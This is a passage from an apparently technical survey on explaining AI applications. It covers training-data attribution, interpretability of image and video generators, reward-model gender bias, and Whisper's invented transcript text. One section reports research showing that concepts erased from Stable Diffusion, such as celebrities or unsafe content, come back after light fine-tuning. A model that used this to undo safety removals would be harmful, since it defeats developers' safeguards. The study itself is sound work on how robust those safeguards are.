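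Even accurate scores applied only to the training run they came from. When the blocks of text stayed the same but the batch size or optimizer changed, the rankings of individual blocks had almost no correlation between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), and changing the random seed gave similarly low values. A chat that strongly affects one version of the shop's assistant might therefore have little effect if the shop retrained it on the same data.

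Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Two categories, worked examples and single-step facts, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks across runs. To measure their overall benefit, Lee and colleagues removed one category at a time and retrained the model. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of text at random. Without single-step facts, it solved 126. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format.

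The same study shows that attribution within one training stage can miss the effect of an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on program code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, and gave both the same 800 updates of arithmetic training. The code model then solved 130 problems and the web-text model 26. Attribution within the arithmetic stage was almost perfectly accurate for both models (LDS of 0.995 and 0.996), but it divided credit only among the arithmetic examples. It could not show that pretraining on code made the arithmetic training far more effective, because both calculations started after pretraining. Detecting that effect required comparing the two pretrained models, as in a crossed design, although each was trained only once.

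It is unclear how well influence scores predict the effects of changing the data in much larger models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores predicted these effects only weakly. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A claim about the source of an answer is more convincing if its author chose the method in advance and then tested the result by retraining.

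### Images with a known source

Retraining a large image generator many times is too expensive, so Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) built a test where they already knew part of the answer. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style, then had it make new pictures of that object or in that style. An attribution method had to find the added pictures among a million others from the pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned more than 18,000 models this way, tested the methods on about 2,100 of them, and used most of the others to train better methods.

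General-purpose image-recognition networks, which only searched for similar pictures, did far better than chance. For objects, the best of them placed 55% of the added photographs among its top ten results, but for styles the best figure was 23%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining pictures also influence the output, so the added picture is only part of the right answer. The test also favours methods that spot one strong influence well. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 unrelated pictures instead, success on the original test predicted performance less well.

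*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) makes the generator unlearn an image it has produced, then measures which training images the generator has become worse at reconstructing. On the customised models, this method worked better than similarity search for artistic styles.

In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues trained a similarity search to imitate an improved version of this slow method. They then tested several methods by retraining a smaller generator, whose training set had about 100,000 images. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the images that a method ranked highest, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much worse it was at reconstructing the picture. The table gives the rise in loss, in thousandths.

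| Images removed | Time per picture | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similar captions | 0.01 seconds | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Similar appearance (DINO) | 0.01 seconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Trained similarity search | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Influence-based method (D-TRAK) | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |

Removing 4,000 random images had no more effect than removing 500, so the 3.5 probably reflects the difference between any two training runs. With 3.5 as the baseline, the trained search achieved about 80% of the slow method's effect in a tiny fraction of the time. This speed matters for paying artists for their influence on a picture, since image services charge only 5 to 10 cents per picture. But the search predicts only how the images rank in influence, not whether one image accounts for most of the influence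 or thousands share it, and a fair payment would depend on that.

Retraining Stable Diffusion itself was again too expensive, so the team could check only that the fast search reproduced the slow method's rankings. Nobody had confirmed those rankings by removing the images and retraining.

### When the pretraining data is closed

OLMoTrace can work with any model, but whoever runs it needs the full training data. The furniture shop does not have its supplier's data, so it cannot search that data or test how the model would behave if a particular document had been left out of training.

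If the shop can fine-tune the starting model again, it can still test its own contribution by leaving out the chats that mention 60 days, ideally in several runs with different random seeds. If the new assistants answer "30 days", those chats were necessary for the error with this starting model. If they still answer "60 days", the cause may be the starting model, the system prompt or a retrieved document, and the shop can test the last two without training.

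Attribution scores could help the shop decide which chats to leave out when the faulty ones are less obvious. The short-window method of Lee and colleagues starts from a checkpoint, so it needs no pretraining data, and the computation it requires does not depend on how long pretraining took. It worked well for the kind of training a brief fine-tune involves, but they tested it only on small models learning arithmetic.

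For the pretraining data, the shop would have to rely on indirect evidence. It could search a public collection of web pages for the sentence about 60 days. Thousands of copies would make pretraining a plausible source, but would not prove that the supplier had used those pages. The shop could also fine-tune an open model such as Olmo 3 on the same chats and trace the error there. Rankings of individual texts did not carry over even between runs of the same small model, so the documents found this way would probably not be the ones that mattered most in the supplier's model. A finding about a whole category, such as the return policies of online shops, would be more likely to hold for both models.

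## How are image and video applications explained?

Besides searching the training data, a company can explain an image application by testing its parts. Suppose a customer of a portrait app types "a surgeon, smiling", and the app returns an image that looks like an old oil painting. After a few hundred requests, the company notices that nearly all the surgeons are men.

The app has four parts. A prompt rewriter, which is a language model, expands the customer's short prompt into a detailed description. A text encoder turns that description into vectors, one for each token. The vectors guide the diffusion model as it turns noise into a picture. A LoRA adapter, which the company trained on old portraits, supplies the style.

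The text encoder is also a pretrained model that many products share. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) names CLIP and T5 as common choices, and larger generators often combine several encoders. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while T5 is a language model. With the rewriter and the diffusion model, the app therefore rests on at least three pretrained models. Two apps with different diffusion models may still share associations that come from the same text encoder. The company can't test the encoder by simply swapping in another, because the diffusion model was trained to use this encoder's vectors.

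The prompt rewriter is the easiest part for the company to test, since it can read the rewriter's output or skip that step, but outsiders usually can't do either. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men and OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before generating the pictures, and they suspect this explains the difference. If so, their DALL-E results reflect the rewriter at least as much as the image model.

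### Varying the strength of the adapter

LoRA allows a direct test of what the company added to the starting model. The company saves one rewritten prompt and fixes the random seed, so every run starts from the same noise. It also keeps the number of steps and all other settings the same. It then sets the weights of each adapted layer to W + sBA and raises s from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the app runs on the starting model, and at s = 1 it runs on the version customers use.

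Suppose the company does this with 200 seeds, and the app draws 150 men at s = 0 and 190 at s = 1. For this prompt, the adapter has raised the share of men from 75% to 95%. Because every seed is used at both settings, the company can also count individual changes, perhaps finding that 42 images changed from a woman to a man and 2 from a man to a woman.

The test isolates the adapter's effect with this diffusion model, text encoder and prompt. It doesn't show whether the 75% comes from the encoder or the diffusion model, and it leaves out the rewriter, whose text stays the same. Only a crossed design would show whether the adapter has a different effect on another diffusion model. If the company adapted the text encoder as well, it has to scale both adapters together. Some adapters also respond to an invented trigger word. The starting model wasn't trained on that word, so the prompt may not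 work as intended at s = 0.

Settings between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret because the adapter acts at every denoising step, and each step builds on the one before, so small effects can compound. If each of 20 steps multiplies some property of the picture by 1 + 0.1s, the total factor is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, at full strength and 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, at half strength. Half the strength thus produces only 29% of the increase. If men start to dominate only above s = 0.7, this compounding may be the reason, rather than anything special the adapter learned.

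A single pair of pictures can also mislead. A picture's layout forms in the early steps, so a slight change there can lead to a different composition, with many differences unrelated to the adapter's training data.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep on a single direction in a model's activations. They kept the prompt, starting noise and settings fixed, and applied the direction only where the picture showed the object they wanted to change. In one example, doubling the strength did not bring a dress any closer to "red dress" by their measure, but it nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture. A company that varies s should therefore measure unintended changes as well as the one it is looking for.

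### Which word affects which region

DAAM, an early method for Stable Diffusion, draws a map of the picture for each word of the prompt. It uses the model's *cross-attention* layers, where the text guides the image. As *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) sets out, such a layer computes a matrix Q from the picture, with a row for each position, and a matrix K from the text, with a row for each word. It then calculates

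A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where d is the length of the rows. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive shares that add up to 1. If a position scores 0 for "a", 2 for "surgeon" and 1 for "smiling", the shares are 9%, 67% and 24%. The column of A for "surgeon" gives that word's share at every position, which is a rough map of where the word had most weight.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged these maps to the size of the picture and combined them across layers, denoising steps and attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation within a layer). They tested how well the maps for nouns outlined the objects, and asked people to rate the maps for all kinds of words. They found that the maps for descriptive adjectives tend to cover too much of the picture, and that naming two things of the same kind, such as two animals, makes the pictures worse.

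Later work refines the averaging. DAAM treats all attention heads alike, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores each head by how strongly it responds to a given visual concept. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate, so a user can see how a word's map changes and which words compete for the same area. For portrait apps that start from the customer's photograph, *I2AM* (2024) maps the connections between patches of the reference photo and patches of the new picture, in both directions.

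The company would not learn much about its surgeons from these maps. The map for "surgeon" might cover the face and the white coat, but it could look the same whether the face is a man's or a woman's. The shares at each position must also add up to 1, so every position gives weight to some word even if the text hardly matters there. The text encoder has already mixed information between the words, so the vector for "surgeon" may carry some of the meaning of its neighbours. Changing "surgeon" to "nurse" with the same seed, and repeating this over many seeds, would be a better test of the word's effect.

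### Features of image generators

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the open image generator SDXL. It was trained to imitate SDXL and can make a picture in one to four steps.

Surkov and colleagues ran the model for one step on 1.5 million prompts and recorded what four of its blocks added to the activations at each of 16 × 16 positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each SAE processes one position at a time, so a feature has a separate strength at each position and an investigator can add it to a single region. They conclude from such interventions that one block mainly determines the composition, another adds details, and a third controls colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth remained unclear.

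Researchers compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with individual neurons and whole activations. They generated two pictures from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny, and moved features from the first run into the second. For eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the intended result than neurons or whole activations did for the same amount of visible change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Adding whole activations, which requires no SAE, was also highly effective.

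The SAEs also worked on SDXL itself, although Surkov and colleagues had trained them on a descendant of it. The explained variance remained high through all of SDXL's denoising steps, and adding features changed its pictures in recognisable ways. But the only score for this reuse is reconstruction, which can be high even when an SAE is otherwise of little use. One of the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on image generators explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were ever active on a large sample of the training data.

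Xu and colleagues measured transfer by how well SAE features changed images. They trained SAEs on SANA-Sprint, another fast generator, and used them on its teacher, the slower SANA model. In 1,000 test cases, they chose the feature that best matched a description such as "red dress", added its direction at the object's position, and measured how much closer the object came to the description. They compared this gain with the gain from a reference direction, calculated from the model's activations with and without the requested change in the prompt. Averaged over 15 SAEs, a single feature achieved 79% of the reference gain on SANA-Sprint and 82% on the teacher.

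The features' gain was smaller on the teacher, falling from 30.6 to 28.4 (in thousandths of a similarity score). The percentage rose only because the reference gain fell further, from 38.8 to 34.8. Xu and colleagues also chose the best strength separately for each case, so even a random direction might have shown some gain, and their main comparison doesn't include one. They also didn't train SAEs on the teacher, which would show how much the transfer lost. Still, a 7% drop in the features' gain suggests that the two models share much of what these features control.

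Explanations of one model may apply less well to models outside its family. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how features affect one another in FLUX.1 [schnell] using transcoders, which approximate what a layer does with a small number of active features. Two of the patterns it found also appeared in FLUX.1 [dev], from the same developer. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, from a different developer, the results for those patterns matched only in direction.

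### Whether people can read the features

People can use such features as an explanation only if they understand what the features represent. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this for six *image encoders*, models that turn pictures into vectors. Two were traditional supervised models, trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models. The researchers trained an SAE on each encoder and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

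In one task, participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new picture. A score of 50 is chance level. In the other task, they described the feature in words. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

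| Encoder | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, same size as those below | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised encoder of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is poor evidence that they do. Features active in a small part of the picture were easier to understand than diffuse ones.

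The comparison may somewhat favour the supervised encoders, because Colin and colleagues chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs, which is close to what supervised encoders learn to do. They also tested only the last layer of image encoders. The portrait app uses a diffusion model and the text half of a model like CLIP, neither of which they tested. But the warning about confidence applies to anyone who labels a generator's features by looking at example pictures.

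### A space of customised models

An app that trains a separate adapter for each customer's face will soon have thousands of closely related models. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to study such models through their weights. The researchers fine-tuned more than 60,000 copies of a diffusion model, each on pictures of one person, and treated each copy's weights as a point in a space they call *weights2weights*.

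Moving along a direction in this space changes the model, so it might give a person a beard in every picture the new model makes, whereas ordinary activation steering changes one picture. The researchers could also fit a new person into the space from a single photograph, and they found similar spaces for dog breeds and types of car.

A company could use such a weight space to check whether its adapters for different customers differ in unexpected ways, without generating any images. But the weights are comparable only because all the models share a starting model and fine-tuning method, so an adapter for a different starting model would have no meaningful place in the space. Like model diffing, the approach misses whatever the models have in common, such as a starting model's tendency to draw surgeons as men.

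### Comparing community fine-tunes with their parents

Thousands of people publish their own versions of open image generators. Vice and colleagues tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and generated images of 100 ordinary objects with each model, three times per object. Their measure of bias covers much more than social bias and combines three quantities that Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

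The first, B, describes how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. It is low if a few of them, such as trees, turn up again and again. The second, H, compares the objects in the prompt with those in a caption that another model writes for the picture. If the prompt asks for an apple and a table and the caption mentions an apple, a table and a bowl, two of the three objects match and H is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The third, M, is the share of pictures in which an image classifier fails to recognise the requested object. The overall score is

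−(ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)),

where a higher number means more bias. On average, general-purpose models and those for realistic photographs scored −1.60 and −1.59, while models for art and anime scored −1.16 and −1.15. Vice and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for a style tends to increase bias.

That comparison provides little evidence about inheritance, because it does not pair each fine-tune with its own starting model. The categories also mix starting models with fine-tunes. SDXL, the starting model for many others, is classed as a photo model, while Juggernaut XL, a fine-tune of SDXL, is classed as a foundation model. The individual scores allow a rough comparison within the SDXL family.

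| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SDXL | −1.45 |
| Juggernaut XL v9 | −2.00 |
| RealVisXL 4.0 (photographs) | −1.59 |
| SDXL Turbo (faster version) | −1.29 |
| Illustrious XL (anime) | −0.87 |

Descendants can evidently score better or worse than their parent. The high score of Illustrious XL needs careful interpretation. Its unrequested objects were more evenly spread than SDXL's (11.6 against 8.7), which counts as less bias. Its overall score is worse because its pictures matched the prompts less well and the classifier failed to recognise 17% of them, possibly because anime drawings are hard to classify. With only 300 pictures per model, small differences in the table may also be due to chance.

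The company's question about surgeons concerns one association in one model, and none of this answers it. The scaling test on the company's own adapter is more informative here than any ranking of categories.

### When erased concepts return

Developers sometimes try to remove a concept, such as a celebrity's face or violent scenes, from an image generator after training. If the removal worked, applications built on the model should not be able to generate that concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven removal methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. After each removal, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the same general kind, such as portraits of other celebrities, and checked whether the erased concept had returned.

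For four of the methods, the table shows how often a recognition program found the erased celebrity or object in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Removal method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | After | Objects, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

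After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 pictures brought some of them back. Erased concepts sometimes appeared even when nobody had asked for them. One model drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane, although the researchers had erased cars from it.

UCE was much more stable. It calculates a change to the cross-attention weights directly, without training the model to forget, so that a celebrity's name leads to something general, such as "a person". Light fine-tuning with LoRA did not bring the celebrities back, and training all the weights brought back very few. But UCE does not work for everything. With unsafe content, 65% of the pictures were still inappropriate after removal, even before any fine-tuning.

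Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which a single direction can illustrate. Let x₀ be a clean picture's value along the direction of the erased concept, let ε be random noise with average 0 and variance 1, and let the noisy value be

x = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε.

The model estimates the noise as wx, and erasing the concept sets w to zero. Further training reduces the average of (wx − ε)², whose slope at w = 0 is

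−2√(1 − α).

If α is 0.36, the slope is −1.6, so the first update moves w away from zero again. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a concept can return whenever the fine-tuning updates overlap with the erased directions. In this simple model, some overlap is unavoidable because x₀ doesn't appear in the slope and the noise reaches every direction. The model explains why erased weights are unstable, but not why UCE holds up much better than ESD. Suriyakumar and colleagues also leave open whether the analysis extends to real, nonlinear networks.

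Returning concepts could mislead a company that relies on the scaling test. Suppose a certain actor had been removed from the portrait app's starting model, and the company's adapter brought him back. He would be absent at s = 0 and present at s = 1, so the adapter would seem to have learned his face, even though the company's pictures never included him. The model learned his face in pretraining, and the adapter only undid the removal. To find this out, the company would need to test the model from before the removal, or at least search its own training pictures.

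### Motion layers in video models

Many early video generators are image generators with added layers. An image model that processes 16 frames separately produces 16 unrelated pictures, so developers inserted *motion layers*, which compare the same position across frames. The image layers relate the positions within each frame. If each frame has 1,024 positions, a motion layer handles 1,024 sequences, each following one position through the 16 frames.

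Guo and others (2023) made AnimateDiff by freezing an image model from the Stable Diffusion family and training only the motion layers on video. Users can insert the trained layers into a community fine-tune of the same image model, so that an anime image generator can make anime clips. The motion layers stay separable from the image model, much as a LoRA adapter does. If the clips show mostly male surgeons, an investigator can switch the motion layers off and check whether the still images do too.

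Stable Video Diffusion, which Blattmann and others released in the same year, also began as an image model with motion layers, but its developers then trained the entire network on video. Removing the motion layers therefore does not restore the original image model, so an investigator has to compare the video model with the earlier image checkpoint.

Most newer open models, such as Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Alibaba's Wan, use a transformer in which each patch of the video can attend to patches at any place and time, instead of having separate motion layers. In the example with 16 frames, that means one sequence of 16,384 positions and about 16 times as many comparisons. Developers still train these models on both images and video, so what the models learn from images affects the videos, but no particular set of layers contains that knowledge. Companies publish too little about the designs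 of the leading commercial generators to tell how many work this way.

### Preference data, reward model and video model

Many developers finish a video model with *alignment tuning*. People choose the better of two pictures for a caption, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the video model towards frames that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the finished videos could come from any of these three stages. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined each of them.

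The analysis began with the preference data. In HPDv2, a public dataset, people preferred pictures of men to pictures of women for 18 of the 26 activities that allowed a comparison. In Pick-a-Pic, another public dataset, people preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18 activities, but that result could easily be due to chance.

Three reward models, HPSv2.0, PickScore and HPSv2.1, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1 on data its developers have not released. A model of the kind that processes the portrait app's prompts therefore also influences what video models are trained to produce. Cai and colleagues had each reward model score pictures of men and women doing the same thing, with a caption that mentioned only "a person". CLIP itself scored the pictures of women slightly higher (−0.07, where a positive number means higher scores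 for men).

Finally, they tuned the same video model, a faster version of the open generator VideoCrafter-2, with each reward model. Their prompts covered 42 activities and seven ethnic groups, always with the word "person". Three vision-language models judged the gender of the main character in each video, and their judgements agreed well with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.89). The table converts the published gender scores into shares of men. It includes two reward models that Cai and colleagues built from 2.94 million pairs of pictures plus some general preference data. The preferred picture in these pairs was always the man for one model and always the woman for the other.

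| Reward model | Its preference for men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that bias in preference data can cause bias in videos through a reward model. The main difference between the two reward models was which picture in each pair counted as better, and reversing those choices changed the share of men by 33 percentage points.

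However, the strength of a reward model's preference did not predict the size of the change. The model built to prefer women had a much stronger preference than HPSv2.1 but shifted the gender balance of the videos slightly less. Even with that model, nearly two thirds of the characters were men, so the starting model seems to account for much of the imbalance. The experiment cannot show whether that imbalance came from the image model VideoCrafter-2 was built on or from the video data.

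Tuning also made a character's apparent gender steadier within each video. The share of videos in which it never changed across 16 sampled frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3% with HPSv2.0. Such changes are a technical fault, so reducing them improves quality, but it also makes the more biased portrayals more consistent.

The results on ethnicity are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues define a group's score as its share of the videos minus 1/7, for seven groups, so no score should fall below −0.14. Several published scores do, including one of −0.43. The scores add up if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared. If so, when the prompt named no ethnicity, 89% of the characters were White before tuning, 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 as reducing the dominance of White characters,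 but by this calculation that dominance increased.

Cai and colleagues also compared two finished models with their starting models, and one result shows why the controlled experiment was necessary. T2V-Turbo-V1 builds on VideoCrafter-2, and its developers used HPSv2.1 and two models that judge whole videos. The share of men rose from 88% in VideoCrafter-2's videos to 92% in T2V-Turbo-V1's, although HPSv2.1 alone had lowered the share sharply in the experiment. Someone who compared only these two models might have blamed HPSv2.1 for the increase.

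## How are speech and music applications explained?

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and adapt. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into activations, and its decoder, which works much like a small language model, writes the transcript one token at a time. Whisper transcribes most speech very well, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. If such a sentence appears in a medical note, it could have come from Whisper, from a company's fine-tuning, from how a program split the recording, or from the language model that wrote the note.

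### Sentences that nobody said

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured the problem on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers split nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people with and without aphasia into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and sent every segment to OpenAI's online Whisper service in both April and May 2023. They checked the two transcripts by hand if they differed by several words and had more words than the person had said. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts added a recipe, with softened butter in the April version and egg wash in the May version.

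The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some described violence, some included made-up names or illnesses, and some contained phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, because this method misses any sentence that Whisper invented in the same words both times.

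The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Speakers with aphasia pause more (41% of their audio contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others), and Koenecke and colleagues suspect that the pauses trigger the invented text. Pauses are probably only part of the explanation, because among speakers with aphasia, the silent share averaged 42.4% in segments with invented text, only slightly more than the 40.6% in the rest.

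Five other companies' services added nothing comparable to the 187 segments, so Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test was weak evidence of where the other services fail. When they retested Whisper in December 2023, after an update, it invented text in only 12 of the 187. Other recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR on noise files that should have produced no text, and each produced some for 25.2% of them.

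Whisper's tendency to invent text may well come from pretraining. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the transcripts by hand, so some stretches of music or silence probably came with unrelated text. Koenecke and colleagues also point to news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Those reports don't describe Whisper's own training data. They are a better reason to wonder whether text Whisper invented ended up in GPT-4's training data.

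### From a transcript to a medical note

*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press report, brought the problem to wider attention. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. According to the report as published in Fortune (2024), Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms, and users had downloaded one recent version of Whisper over 4.2 million times in a month.

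Nabla, whose assistant writes notes for more than 45,000 clinicians, responded publicly. Raison and Humeau, in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, confirm that the company started from Whisper but say that it trained its model further on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. The product also splits each note into single facts and keeps only those that a language model can confirm from the transcript and the patient's details. This can catch facts that the note-writing model made up, but it is unlikely to catch sentences that the recogniser made up, because they are already in the transcript used for checking.

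Nabla (2024) also ran its model on the 187 segments, and its reviewers found no invented text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an updated Whisper had already got all but 12 of the segments right ten months earlier. Testing on these segments also can't detect failures that Nabla's own training introduced. A better test would run new consultation recordings through both Nabla's model and the version of Whisper it started from.

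Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) describes an earlier version of the product, which used three models in sequence. Microsoft's recogniser wrote a live transcript, Nabla's fine-tuned Whisper corrected it, and a language model wrote the note. Whisper large-v2 got 26.7% of English medical terms wrong, and Nabla's fine-tuned version got 19.6% wrong. This improvement concerns words that somebody said, so the model could still add sentences during pauses.

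To find the source of an invented sentence, an investigator needs the recording and the text from every step. If the sentence is in the note but not in the transcript, the note-writing model added it. If it is in the transcript, the investigator can run the same audio through the fine-tuned transcription model and its starting model with the same settings. This takes several runs because the output can vary. If the starting model adds text in 14 of 20 runs and the fine-tuned model does so in 15, fine-tuning isn't needed to explain the error. If the starting model never adds text, fine-tuning is the likely cause.

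The investigator should also change where the audio is split. If the sentence disappears when the piece no longer starts with eight seconds of silence, the splitting contributed, even though the weakness is in Whisper. Nobody can run these tests afterwards on most of Nabla's consultations, because for privacy reasons the company does not store recordings by default.

Two products can behave differently even with identical weights. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that vLLM, a common program for running models, lacks the thresholds that Whisper's own software uses to suppress text when the audio is silent.

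### What fine-tuned copies inherit

Zolkepli tested two public Malay fine-tunes of Whisper on audio without speech. The developers had included such audio in the fine-tunes' training data. The table compares each fine-tune with its own starting model. The first three columns of figures show how often the model wrote words when it should have written nothing. For the last column, a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and the figures show how often the model recognised them.

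| Model | Silence | Music | Other sounds | Spoken phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Its Malay fine-tune | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Its Malay fine-tune | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

Both fine-tunes inherited the flaw in a weaker form, and both became worse at recognising real phrases. Zolkepli concludes that they learned to write less rather than to detect silence. This is probably part of the explanation, since the second fine-tune wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. But the spoken phrases were in 83 languages, and the Malay training had badly damaged both models' accuracy in most other languages, which would also lower the figures in the last column.

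Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without 22,845 extra clips of a synthetic voice speaking phrases Whisper tends to invent. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the extra clips produced words for fewer real recordings without speech, and in 32 it recognised more spoken phrases. The model Zolkepli considers best produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3.

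This is good evidence that fine-tuning can correct an inherited flaw without stopping the model from producing output. However, the test phrases came from the same collection of synthetic speech as the training clips, so the gain may be smaller with real voices. Every fine-tuned model was also less accurate than large-v3 on a test of 58 languages.

### Looking for the cause inside Whisper

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, tested whether Whisper's activations contain information about whether anyone is speaking. They trained linear probes on 400 clips with speech and 400 without, focusing on non-speech clips for which Whisper had written coherent words. Probes on the decoder's activations at the end of the transcript were 100% accurate at layers 10 to 28 of 32. The activations therefore seem to contain the information, even though it does not stop the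 decoder from writing. However, the decoder has processed its own transcript by that point, so the probes may have partly detected stock phrases such as "thank you".

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for the invented text. Each layer of the decoder has 20 heads for self-attention, which relates the words of the transcript to one another. The researchers switched off one head position at a time (head 1 in every layer, for example) and ran large-v3 on 8,732 short recordings of city sounds, counting any output as invented text. They also measured the word error rate on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

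| Change to the decoder | Text written for city sounds | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 28.91% | 15.87% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

The retraining used 105 hours of audio without speech, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Retraining three head positions worked very well, but retraining the whole decoder produced a model that was useless for speech.

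Wang and colleagues say that the three positions account for over 75% of the invented text. But switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone, so the effects do not add up in a way that supports that share. They also describe 12 other positions as robust to noise because switching off any one of them raised the rate, but the rate was already 99.97% and could rise by no more than 0.03 points.

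Glazer and colleagues studied a related fault, in which Whisper gets stuck repeating a phrase. They collected 102 recordings prone to this and used *activation patching*, which replaces one component's activations with those from a clean recording. Patching the cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. Patching self-attention made no measurable difference.

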